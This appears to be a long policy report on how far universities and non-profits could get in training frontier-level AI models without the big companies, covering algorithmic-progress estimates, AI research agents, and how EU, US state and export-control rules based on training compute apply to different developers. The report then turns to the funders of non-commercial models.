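Alibaba publishes many of its smaller models but has kept several of its largest ones closed, including Qwen3-Max in 2025 and Qwen3.7-Max in May 2026. In July it promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The only Alibaba model in Artificial Analysis' November list had 27 billion parameters, which suggests that the company hadn't yet released the larger model's weights. Few outsiders could fine-tune a model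 that large, which makes its release less important to most of them.

Other companies have become more open. Baidu published nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 models and other projects in 2025. Mozilla reports that a major American lab returned to releasing open weights in the summer of 2026. Amazon's Nova models of 2024 were closed, but it also had an open-weight model by December.

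These changes make a complete end to releases unlikely in the near future, but only a few companies supply the strongest models. In the November list, the next-best model was 13 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best American model was 15 points behind.

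## How far would outsiders get without the companies?

With current public budgets, an outsider could probably train a model as good as a typical frontier model of late 2026 by about 2029, if training methods keep improving at their recent pace. But companies have supplied most of those improvements, and outsiders who had to rely on their own ideas might need more than a decade. Nobody seems to have published such a forecast. The times below are this report's own calculations from published figures, and they are better for comparing assumptions than for predicting a year.

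### From Apertus to 10^26 operations

The largest non-commercial training run appears to be that of Apertus, a Swiss model. Its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP for the run. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes training the same model on another 2 trillion tokens, which adds roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Falcon-180B used little more than half as much compute as Apertus. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a model from a university in Abu Dhabi that may have used nearly as much as Apertus. Its developers report that it beats Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which was then about 15 months old.

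Training a model near the 2026 frontier takes about 10^26 FLOP, 15 times as much as the original Apertus run. The gap may be smaller for some models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said some of the company's 2026 models used far less than 10^26 FLOP. The gap is probably larger for the very best models. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as Nesov guesses, it used about 45 times as much as the original Apertus run.

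Better methods gradually close the gap. Suppose the gap is G, the outsider's compute grows once by a factor b, and methods improve by a factor a each year. The time to close the gap is then

T = log(G/b) ÷ log a

With G = 15, b = 1 and a = 3, T is about 2.5 years, or spring 2029. If methods improve sixfold a year (a = 6), T is 1.5 years.

This assumes that outsiders already use methods as good as the companies', which is too generous. Mertens and colleagues compared small developers with each of ten companies, and the smallest handicap they estimated was 2.3-fold. That handicap would raise T from 2.5 years to 3.2. Cheaper chips would lower T. If hardware performance per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year, outsiders on a fixed budget would close the original gap, without this handicap, in two years.

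### How fast do methods improve?

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The paper covers models from 2012 to 2023 and focuses on pre-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, puts the rate at about sixfold. Epoch AI's capabilities index is based on its method.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several other estimates. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives 3.5-fold for pre-training and post-training together, and Ho estimated tenfold in a 2026 article for Epoch AI. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply 2.5-fold for frontier-sized pre-training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

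The highest figures are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI. The analysis finds that the compute later developers needed to match a capability someone had already reached fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025.

| Yearly improvement | Estimate | Time to close a 15-fold gap |
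| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | 6.7 years |
| 2.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, frontier-sized runs | 2.9 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.5 years |
| 3.5-fold | Whitfill and colleagues | 2.2 years |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.5 years |
| 10-fold | Ho, 2026 | 1.2 years |
| 16- to 60-fold | MIRI | 8 to 12 months |

MIRI's rate may be too high for outsiders, even though they are the ones catching up. It depends heavily on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute for the capability they got, so any later model at the same level looks very efficient by comparison. Distillation from stronger models also makes developers who are catching up look efficient, and without the companies there would be fewer stronger models to distill.

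The threefold and sixfold rates are safer, though outsiders' runs are smaller than the companies' and may benefit less from the same ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this, in which better methods stop helping once they outgrow the available compute. A developer on fixed hardware would then stop making progress, however good the methods became.

### Changing one assumption at a time

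If companies stopped training new models but their released weights stayed in circulation, outsiders could start from a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, perhaps six months behind the frontier, instead of from nothing. The frontier's effective compute (operations multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) has been growing roughly 12-fold a year, because methods improve about threefold and training runs grow about fourfold. Six months of that growth is a factor of √12, or 3.5. If outsiders improved methods threefold a year, they would close that gap in 1.1 years.

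They would do this by training the released model further. Apertus 1.5 was made this way on a smaller scale. Its continued pre-training took about an eighth of the original compute and, together with new post-training, improved results on nearly every benchmark. Continuing to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would need far more hardware, but a national supercomputer has enough chips to hold it.

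Now suppose companies kept doing research but published no weights, papers or code. Academics developed 19% of the techniques in Barnett's catalogue. If they also supply 19% of progress on a logarithmic scale, outsiders' methods would improve by a factor of 3^0.19, or about 1.23, each year. Closing the 15-fold gap would take 13 years. Total secrecy is unlikely, because researchers change jobs and anyone can study what a product does. If half of the companies' ideas reached outsiders, outsiders' methods would improve 1.9-fold a year and the gap would take about four years to close.

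Companies already guard this kind of information. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

If companies gave up research altogether, progress would slow for everyone. Barnett's count again suggests 1.24-fold improvement a year and a wait of 13 years. A simple economic model of research gives a similar figure. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort, which combines people and computing, has roughly tripled each year while methods also improved threefold. On that assumption, sustaining the same rate of progress took ever more effort. In the simplest model with that property, constant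 effort adds the same amount to efficiency every year instead of multiplying it. A 15-fold improvement would then take about 13 years even if every company researcher kept working with 2026 hardware.

Whitfill and colleagues reach a related conclusion about METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. In their model, the time horizon can keep growing exponentially only if compute does too.

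Thirteen years may still be too pessimistic. Some company researchers would move to universities and bring unpublished ideas with them. Outsiders' share of the credit for past advances also understates what they could do alone, because academics would have found some of the companies' ideas a little later. For example, Google's researchers were only months ahead of the Stanford group on part of FlashAttention.

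More money would also have a large effect. An Apertus-style run with ten times the compute would reach 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the remaining gap would close in about four months. Renting the chips would cost around $210 million. If the final run took up the same share of research compute as Epoch AI found at three companies, the whole programme would need between $0.9 billion and $2.2 billion of computing.

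| Assumption | Time if methods improve 3-fold a year | Time if 6-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Companies stop training, released weights remain | 1.1 years | 0.9 years |
| Companies publish nothing, half their ideas leak | 4.1 years | 2.5 years |
| Outsiders have only their own new ideas | 13 years | 8 years |
| Public budgets grow tenfold | 4 months | 3 months |

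The result depends most on the supply of new methods. Losing the companies' ideas adds about ten years at the threefold rate, whereas spending ten times as much saves about two. Money still matters because a government can directly increase its spending, which it can't do with the supply of good ideas.

Two of these changes would probably happen together, because a company that stopped training models would have little reason to keep researching how to train them. Outsiders would then start from released weights but improve on them only 1.24-fold a year, and would take about six years to reach the late-2026 frontier. Six years is probably the best single guess if the companies simply left the field, though outsiders could shorten it considerably by hiring the companies' former staff.

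### Advancing the frontier

If companies stay in business, the frontier will have moved by the time outsiders reach its 2026 level. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The figures measure log-perplexity on OpenAI's own code, which falls as a model gets better at predicting that code. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. The faster decline has been seen on one measure at one company for less than a year, so it is too early to call it a lasting trend.

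Companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased models on a chart that Anthropic published in December 2026. The newest, from November, scores well above Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's own index.

An outsider that had the companies' methods but kept its training runs at Apertus's size would currently be about 13 months behind, assuming effective compute at the frontier grows 12-fold a year. The lag would grow by nearly seven months each year because the companies keep making their runs bigger. A tenfold increase in the outsider's budget would reduce the lag by 11 months, but only once. Companies can match an increase like that quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and at that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months.

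If the companies left, outsiders would eventually be in the lead and could advance the frontier themselves. But with methods improving 1.24-fold a year and hardware about 1.36-fold, the effective compute of a fixed budget would grow only 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, outsiders would need roughly five years to make the progress that the frontier has recently been making in one.

### Do low-budget models converge on the frontier?

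A lag can grow without widening the difference in what models can do, because once a model is good enough at a task, further improvement may hardly matter. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) works out when a developer on a small fixed budget ends up performing nearly as well as one whose spending grows exponentially.

In their model, both developers benefit equally from better methods (2.8-fold a year) and better hardware (1.36-fold). The frontier developer also spends three times as much each year. If both start with effective compute C₀, the small developer has 3.8^t × C₀ after t years and the frontier developer has 11.4^t × C₀. As in the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, the avoidable part of a model's prediction error falls as A × C^(−α). The difference between the two developers' errors is therefore

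A × [(3.8^t × C₀)^(−α) − (11.4^t × C₀)^(−α)]

The difference widens for about 0.55/α years, then shrinks towards zero because both terms do. Gundlach and colleagues measured α at 0.093 for a modern Transformer, which puts the peak at six years. Fogelson and colleagues say that halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute, which implies an α of 0.154 and a peak at three and a half years.

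More generally, the paper proves that on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100%, the two developers converge because both approach the ceiling. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. The logarithm of each developer's compute grows roughly in proportion to time, so the ratio between the two logarithms settles at a constant. Taking a second logarithm turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, so even a measure that grows as slowly as log log C leaves a permanent gap.

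Two measures of the same skill can lead to opposite conclusions about whether two agents are close in ability. Suppose an agent makes an error with probability ε at each step of a task, and one error ruins the task. The longest task it finishes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps, which is about 69 steps at a 1% error rate and about 690 at a 0.1% error rate. On a test of single steps, agents with these error rates score 99% and 99.9%, so they look almost equal even though the second can finish tasks ten times as long.

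Fogelson and colleagues also apply the model to METR's time horizon. They put both developers level at GPT-4 in March 2023 and assume that the frontier's time horizon doubles every seven months. The small developer follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Their formula gives these results:

| Date | Frontier time horizon | Low-budget time horizon | Frontier success on one-hour tasks | Low-budget success on one-hour tasks |
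| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2026 | 8 hours | 1.1 hours | 86% | 52% |
| January 2030 | 320 hours | 8 hours | 99% | 86% |

On one-hour tasks, the gap shrinks from 34 percentage points to 13, while the ratio between the time horizons grows from about 7 to 38. These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts, but they show why people can look at the same trend and disagree about whether outsiders are catching up.

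The right measure depends on what people want from a model. Chess programs have kept improving for decades, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so further gains make no difference to someone who only wants to beat people. A hospital that needs reliable summaries of patients' notes is in a similar position. Further gains do matter to a firm that wants an agent to run a month-long engineering project. They also matter to a trader who has to be faster than everyone else, because being nearly as good as the frontier is worth little when rewards go only to the best.

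The convergence result also depends on shared progress. Fogelson and colleagues accept that companies may keep their methods secret, but argue that low-budget developers still converge in the long run if some progress reaches them. That is correct, but convergence could take a very long time. With only their own ideas, outsiders would advance at about 20% of the frontier's speed, instead of 55%.

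A more basic problem with using this result to predict who will have the best models is that developers replace a test once the leading models get nearly everything right. A low-budget developer could eventually match the frontier on every current test and still never have the most capable model, because by then researchers would be using harder tests. The result is much better evidence that particular skills will spread than that outsiders will reach the frontier.

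### Who gains from AI research agents?

AI agents that can do research might change these rates. A professor with eight chips and three students could rent agents that do the work of a large research staff. Whether that helps the professor catch up depends on how well research labour can substitute for computing power.

Research labour and compute are complements if each is of little use without the other, as when a researcher can't test an idea without chips, and substitutes if more of one can replace the other. The table below uses made-up numbers. A company has 10 units of research labour (L) and 100 of compute (E), while an outsider has the same labour and 1 unit of compute. Agents then give both ten times as much labour.

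| How labour and compute combine | Research output | Company's gain | Outsider's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong complements | 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/E) | 5.5-fold | 1.1-fold |
| In between | √(L × E) | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Perfect substitutes | L + E | 1.8-fold | 9.2-fold |

The outsider closes the gap only if labour can replace compute fairly easily. If the two are strong complements, cheap labour mostly benefits whoever has the chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an inconclusive attempt by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu to estimate from variation in prices how easily labour replaces compute.

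Other evidence points towards complements, at least inside companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But METR's assessment found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems only about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to AP (2026). The figures cover different periods, and engineers can write code that adds little, but something other than writing code seems to be holding research back. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering raises overall progress only 1.15- to 1.2-fold, partly because experiments need compute.

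Agents also use compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute devoted to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Outsiders need compute for their agents too, and they usually have to buy it from one of the companies they want to catch up with.

Agents could still help outsiders a great deal by choosing better experiments. Anthropic has tested Claude against human researchers on AI research decisions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its Mythos Preview model beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The win rate doesn't measure how much compute the better decisions would save.

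Even so, it is encouraging for a group short of chips. If agents halved the compute needed for exploratory work, which Ai2 estimates can be 82% of the total, the total would fall by 41%. However, the final training run would need as much compute as before, and companies can use the same agents to save on much larger experimental budgets.

Results on longer research tasks are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues summarise tests that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026, in which models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but seldom solved complex debugging problems. They also cite Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, who studied four attempts at autonomous research by language models and found weaknesses in execution and in taste, the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing. Stronger models have come out since, so these weaknesses may have shrunk.

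Agents therefore seem to do best on well-defined problems with a measurable goal, and to struggle more with completing a whole project. That would make them useful for contests like the one that helped produce Muon, where outsiders already do well. Agents would help outsiders less with ideas that researchers can only test on thousands of chips.

Better agents could also widen the gap. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would start to speed up by itself, without more people or chips, if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since early 2025, and they think it has been rising. The first company to reach the threshold could pull away from everyone else, unless it was held back by a lack of compute for experiments.

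The companies have the strongest agents and can use a new model for research before anyone else can buy it. Suppose, as an illustration, that agents' value to research doubled every six months. Cloutier and colleagues assumed a delay of 114 days for Fable. With that delay, an outsider's agents would be about two-thirds as useful as the company's own.

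## What do rules aimed at holders of compute catch and miss?

To oversee the most capable AI systems, governments have mostly written rules about computing power. As of late 2026, these rules place heavy duties on a small number of large companies and very few on outsiders. Apertus, which appears to be the largest non-commercial model, has used about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, including later training. That is three-quarters of the threshold for the European Union's strictest duties and less than a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

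### Why regulators look at chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main argument for regulating compute, which is that governments can detect, withhold and count it more easily than the other ingredients of AI, namely data, algorithms and skilled people.

Big clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, before counting networking, storage and cooling. Small clusters are much less visible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that BLOOM's training run used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, less than a typical American supermarket uses.

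Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, but nobody can recall a published method. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips also have known speeds, so a regulator can work out whether a cluster is big enough for a given training run, but has no comparable way to measure a research team's talent.

Very few firms make the hardware. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. A government with influence over any of these companies can affect the supply to everyone else.

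Sastry and colleagues think that regulating a model only once it is in use would be too late for the most serious risks. A few dozen chips can run a copy of a large model, and anyone who has the weights can pass them on.

They also describe the limits of their approach. Better algorithms and hardware reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and some specialised models could be dangerous without much compute. Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, so somebody has to report it. They also recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy, so the laws' omission of a professor with eight chips is partly intentional.

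### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider then has to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, though it can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable, and Article 51(3) lets it change the threshold. Ansari points out that the Act has no formula for updating the threshold automatically, although the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months.

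Lighter duties apply below 10^25 FLOP. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggests treating a language model as general-purpose from about 10^23 FLOP. The provider of such a model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright.

The Act has two exemptions that matter to outsiders. It doesn't apply to models that a developer creates and puts into service solely for scientific research. A university that puts a chatbot's weights online for everyone probably doesn't qualify. The Act also drops the documentation duties for a model with a free and open-source licence, if its provider publishes the weights and information about its architecture and use. The duties on training data and copyright remain. The open-source exemption doesn't cover models that count as a systemic risk, so a provider that publishes the weights of a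 model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP still has the documentation duties.

People who adapt somebody else's model mostly escape a provider's duties. The guidelines suggest imposing those duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute used for the original. The adaptation that produced the s1 reasoning model used about 1/350,000 of the original model's compute.

### California, New York and Illinois

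California's law SB 53 took its final form in September 2025. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a frontier model as a broad, general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a person or organisation that has trained such a model or begun to. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

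Most of the duties apply only to developers that meet both the compute test and the revenue test (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Soon after the law passed, outside analysts thought that only a few models exceeded 10^26 FLOP. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments.

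A developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or plans to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. A university that fine-tunes a huge downloaded model therefore doesn't seem to qualify, however much compute the original training run used.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two tests. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue test. The original act also covered distilled models, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

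The bill text from the New York State Senate exempts accredited colleges and universities "in New York State", but only to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. This is narrower than the exemption for universities that law firms often describe. The act also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium in the state. It would not exempt a group at Stanford, and California's law has no exemption for universities.

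Illinois followed in July 2026 with a similar law for developers that have more than $500 million in revenue and use massive computing power (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Illinois became the third state with such a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The state laws may not last in their present form. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill in Congress that would override state AI laws for three years. In mid-November, SB 53 was still California's only substantial binding AI safety law, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Newer California laws on AI auditors don't require developers to be audited. In September the governor asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory independent checks and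 emergency shutdown.

### Export controls and cloud providers

Export controls restrict where chips can go. American rules from October 2022 and October 2023 require companies to get a licence to sell AI chips above certain performance limits to China, and also cover the equipment for making such chips. In January 2026 the US government relaxed its policy for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, and began to consider licences case by case.

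These controls work a little like a cap on a whole country's compute. They apply equally to companies and universities, so a Chinese professor faces the same restriction as DeepSeek. But once a chip is sold, the controls do little to reveal who uses it or for what. Ansari describes proposals to extend them to cloud services, since a customer who can't buy a chip might rent one in another country.

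In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also imposed duties on the owners of clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had fast internal connections. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s, four times as many chips as Europe's JUPITER supercomputer has. The order also set out identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

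Cloud providers would be useful sources of information because they already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. In tests, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but the tests didn't include customers trying to disguise their work. Each provider also sees only its own customers, and none sees what a company does on chips it owns.

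Without such checks, regulators have to trust what developers tell them. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to verify reported compute, and that the UK relies on voluntary testing. Meters built into the chips could help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread, so they would not be common before the early 2030s.

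### Four cases

The table applies these rules to a frontier company, a non-profit that trains a large open model, a volunteer network, and a university group that publishes a method. The non-profit appears twice because its duties depend heavily on the size of its model. The duties under New York's rules start in January 2027.

| Case | EU AI Act | California and New York | US export controls on chips |
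| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier company, model above 10^26 FLOP | Strictest duties | All duties, if revenue is above $500 million | Restrict purchases for China, not within the US |
| Non-profit, open model the size of Apertus | Light duties at most | None | No effect in the US |
| Non-profit, open model above 10^26 FLOP | Strictest duties, if the release counts as commercial | Short reports and incident reporting | No effect in the US |
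| Volunteer network, model the size of Covenant-72B | Light duties at most | None | Restrict shipments of chips, not joining a run with a chip already owned |
| University group that publishes a method | None | None | None |

A non-profit could soon cross the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Apertus would need only a third more compute to reach it, and a whole run of that size costs about $16 million at the $2.35 per chip-hour used earlier. The developer could then face the EU's strictest duties while its model was still well behind the frontier. However, the Act applies to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not users pay. EU guidance on product rules accepts that a non-profit can act commercially, so whether the Act applied would depend on how the developer offered the model.

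A non-profit would have to spend roughly $160 million on one training run before California's or New York's law applied to it. It would then have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But New York's main civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that failed to report might not pay anything.

The revenue test counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI. Stanford University takes in billions of dollars a year, mostly from hospitals, tuition, research grants and the like. If it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, it would probably be a large frontier developer in California, but a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and few sales would not. It is also unclear how the test treats a non-profit funded by donations, because the New York text doesn't define "gross revenues".

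New York's definition of a "person" includes any "group of persons acting in concert". A volunteer network could therefore count as a single developer, though the definition doesn't specify which volunteer would have to file the report. The question is hypothetical for now, because Covenant-72B, which a start-up organised, used about a two-hundredth of the compute that would bring it under the state laws. The definition is also limited to nongovernmental organisations, so a public body that trained a frontier model would apparently have no duties.

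The university group is outside every rule in the table because the thresholds apply to trained models, not papers. US export rules also exempt published research. Yet a good method can increase the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, so the thresholds can become outdated even if everyone follows the rules. The optimiser Muon, for example, came from cheap experiments and was later used to train DeepSeek-V4. Governments would find such work hard to regulate even if they wanted to, and most of it is harmless.

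### Barnett's test of compute caps

A compute cap would go further than these laws. Barnett considers two kinds. One limits the number of operations in a given period, for example to 10^21 FLOP a month, which is about what one H100 can do running nonstop. The other limits hardware, for example to five H100s.

To estimate how much compute caps would slow the discovery of new methods, Barnett asked which of the 36 techniques in the catalogue of pre-training methods could have been developed under them. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, would have allowed about half. Eight H100s could perform that much computation in a week, and renting them for that time would cost about $3,300. A cap of eight H100s would also have allowed about half.

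The cap on operations would have affected companies more than universities. Six of the seven academic techniques took less than 10^21 FLOP and would have passed. If 18 techniques passed in total, only 12 of the 29 company techniques did. The hardware cap would have been harder on academics, since one of their techniques, context parallelism, needed the equivalent of about 400 H100s.

Counting techniques also hides how much more some matter than others. The Transformer passes both tests, while the Chinchilla experiments would have broken the cap on operations. Gundlach and colleagues credit the Transformer with 72% of the compute savings, so by their measure the cap would have allowed well over half of the progress. But the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, and under a strict cap nobody could have trained a model large enough to get the full benefit.

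Barnett's test may overstate the effect of caps because researchers would adapt. They could run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner or let their hardware run for longer. Eight H100s running for a year could do about 10^23 FLOP, enough for the Chinchilla experiments, so a cap on hardware alone restricts total compute less than it appears to. Scarcity might also lead researchers to look for methods that need less compute. However, modest savings wouldn't change the result much, because the techniques differ so widely in the compute they took that doubling the cap would allow only a few more.

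There are also good reasons to think the test understates the effect. Barnett counted only the experiments in each technique's original paper, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing to confirm that a method still works at scale. For Muon, one such test took about 10^23 FLOP, fifty times the GPT-2 cap. Without one, a company might not risk an expensive run on a new method. Techniques also build on one another. If a cap blocked half of them, and each of the others depended on one earlier technique picked at random, only about a quarter of all techniques would survive.

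New techniques now need much more compute than old ones, which is the biggest reason for caution. Barnett thinks caps at the levels projected for the median technique in 2028 (10^24 FLOP or around 1,000 H100s) might slow progress, even though they would be a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used for frontier models in 2025. In 2028, a cap at GPT-2's level would block far more than half of new techniques, unless researchers found ways to work with less compute.

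The result is therefore better evidence about the past than about a future cap. Barnett, who favours giving up some speed for safety, nevertheless concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and that governments would have to combine them with other measures. Barnett also infers that American export controls won't do much to slow the invention of new methods in rival countries. DeepSeek's own techniques and Moonshot's work on Muon are consistent with that view.

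### Is it enough to watch the biggest clusters?

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for training thresholds to work. Training advanced models must require large clusters that somebody monitors, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Supporters of compute rules mostly rely on the first condition, and critics tend to doubt the second.

The first condition seems to hold for now. Companies built over 90% of notable models in 2025, and public supercomputers have at most a few per cent of the world's AI computing power. Decentralised training hasn't changed that. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) expect the largest companies to keep their lead, since they can adopt any improvement that volunteers discover and run it on far more chips. They also expect export controls to stay relevant for the foreseeable future.

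Kryś and colleagues distinguish two developments that people often confuse. One is a company spreading a single training run over several of its own data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5. This makes the run harder to recognise from outside, but the law can still hold the company responsible. The other is a network with many owners and no coordinator. None existed when they wrote, but one would be a bigger problem because a regulator would have nobody it could order to stop.

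A developer could divide a training run among compute providers so that none of them sees its full size. Providers could detect this more easily if they shared information, but sharing it raises questions of privacy and trade secrets. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, or lowering the size at which monitoring begins. A lower threshold for monitoring means the government has to watch a larger number of ordinary laboratories and businesses.

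Efficiency gains are a more immediate problem. At recent rates of improvement, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about one to two years. A fixed threshold can still identify the largest training runs, but it will no longer match the compute a particular capability requires. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore suggests using compute as a first filter to decide which models need closer examination.

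Some capability also comes from outside the main training run. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* found that every regime it compared used training compute as its trigger and none attached duties to inference, the work of running a finished model. A developer can often get better answers by letting a model work longer on each problem. The developer can also start from an existing model or train on a stronger model's outputs. None of these methods needs a training run above the threshold, and many developers use them for ordinary reasons such as cost.

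Compute rules are good at identifying which organisations lead the field but much worse at identifying every dangerous model. How much that matters depends on how quickly a capability spreads. In cybersecurity, open-weight models are six to seven months behind, so a report from the first company to develop a capability could give a government about that much warning. The report would do little to control the capability once people could download a model that has it.

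### Where to draw the line

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP can even miss the companies' own leading models. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than that, even with post-training included. California and New York also count post-training, so these models seem to fall outside the states' definition of a frontier model. Anthropic presumably remains a frontier developer as long as it has trained at least one model above the threshold, but its safety framework only has to cover frontier models, and only new frontier models need a report on release. Anthropic publishes long safety reports anyway.

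The European threshold has a similar gap. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took slightly less training compute than the first version of Apertus. Yet Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5, while Apertus was far behind the frontier. No compute threshold could include Kimi K2.5 without also including Apertus. The Commission could still designate Kimi K2.5 individually because of its capabilities.

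Moving a threshold in either direction has drawbacks. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's figure to 10^26 FLOP, which would let outsiders train much larger models without being covered but would probably exempt most of the 2026 Claude models. Lowering the American figure to 10^25 would cover more company models, and perhaps the next generation of university and non-profit models. A revenue test for the heavier duties would help, because few outsiders have $500 million a year in revenue. It would make sense for the test to exclude a university's income from hospitals and tuition.

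California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions, though the legislature decides. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions in putting the law into practice. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value depends partly on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date.

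A test based on capability would address the problem more directly, but it fits poorly with the department's instructions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. Before training a model, a developer knows roughly how many operations it plans to use but can't be sure what the model will be able to do.

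## What can funders change, and should they support or restrain outsiders?

A few governments, foundations and technology companies pay for almost every large model built outside commercial labs. They can decide whether such a model gets made and on what terms its makers release it. They have much less influence over research that is cheap enough for almost anyone to fund, and their grants give them no influence over the companies that train nearly all frontier models.

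### Who pays

Large outside projects usually combine public money with company hardware. The table gives examples of each kind of funder.

| Funder | Example | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science agency | US National Science Foundation | About $75 million to Ai2 over five years |
| Public supercomputing centre | Jean Zay in France, Alps in Switzerland | Computing for BLOOM and Apertus |
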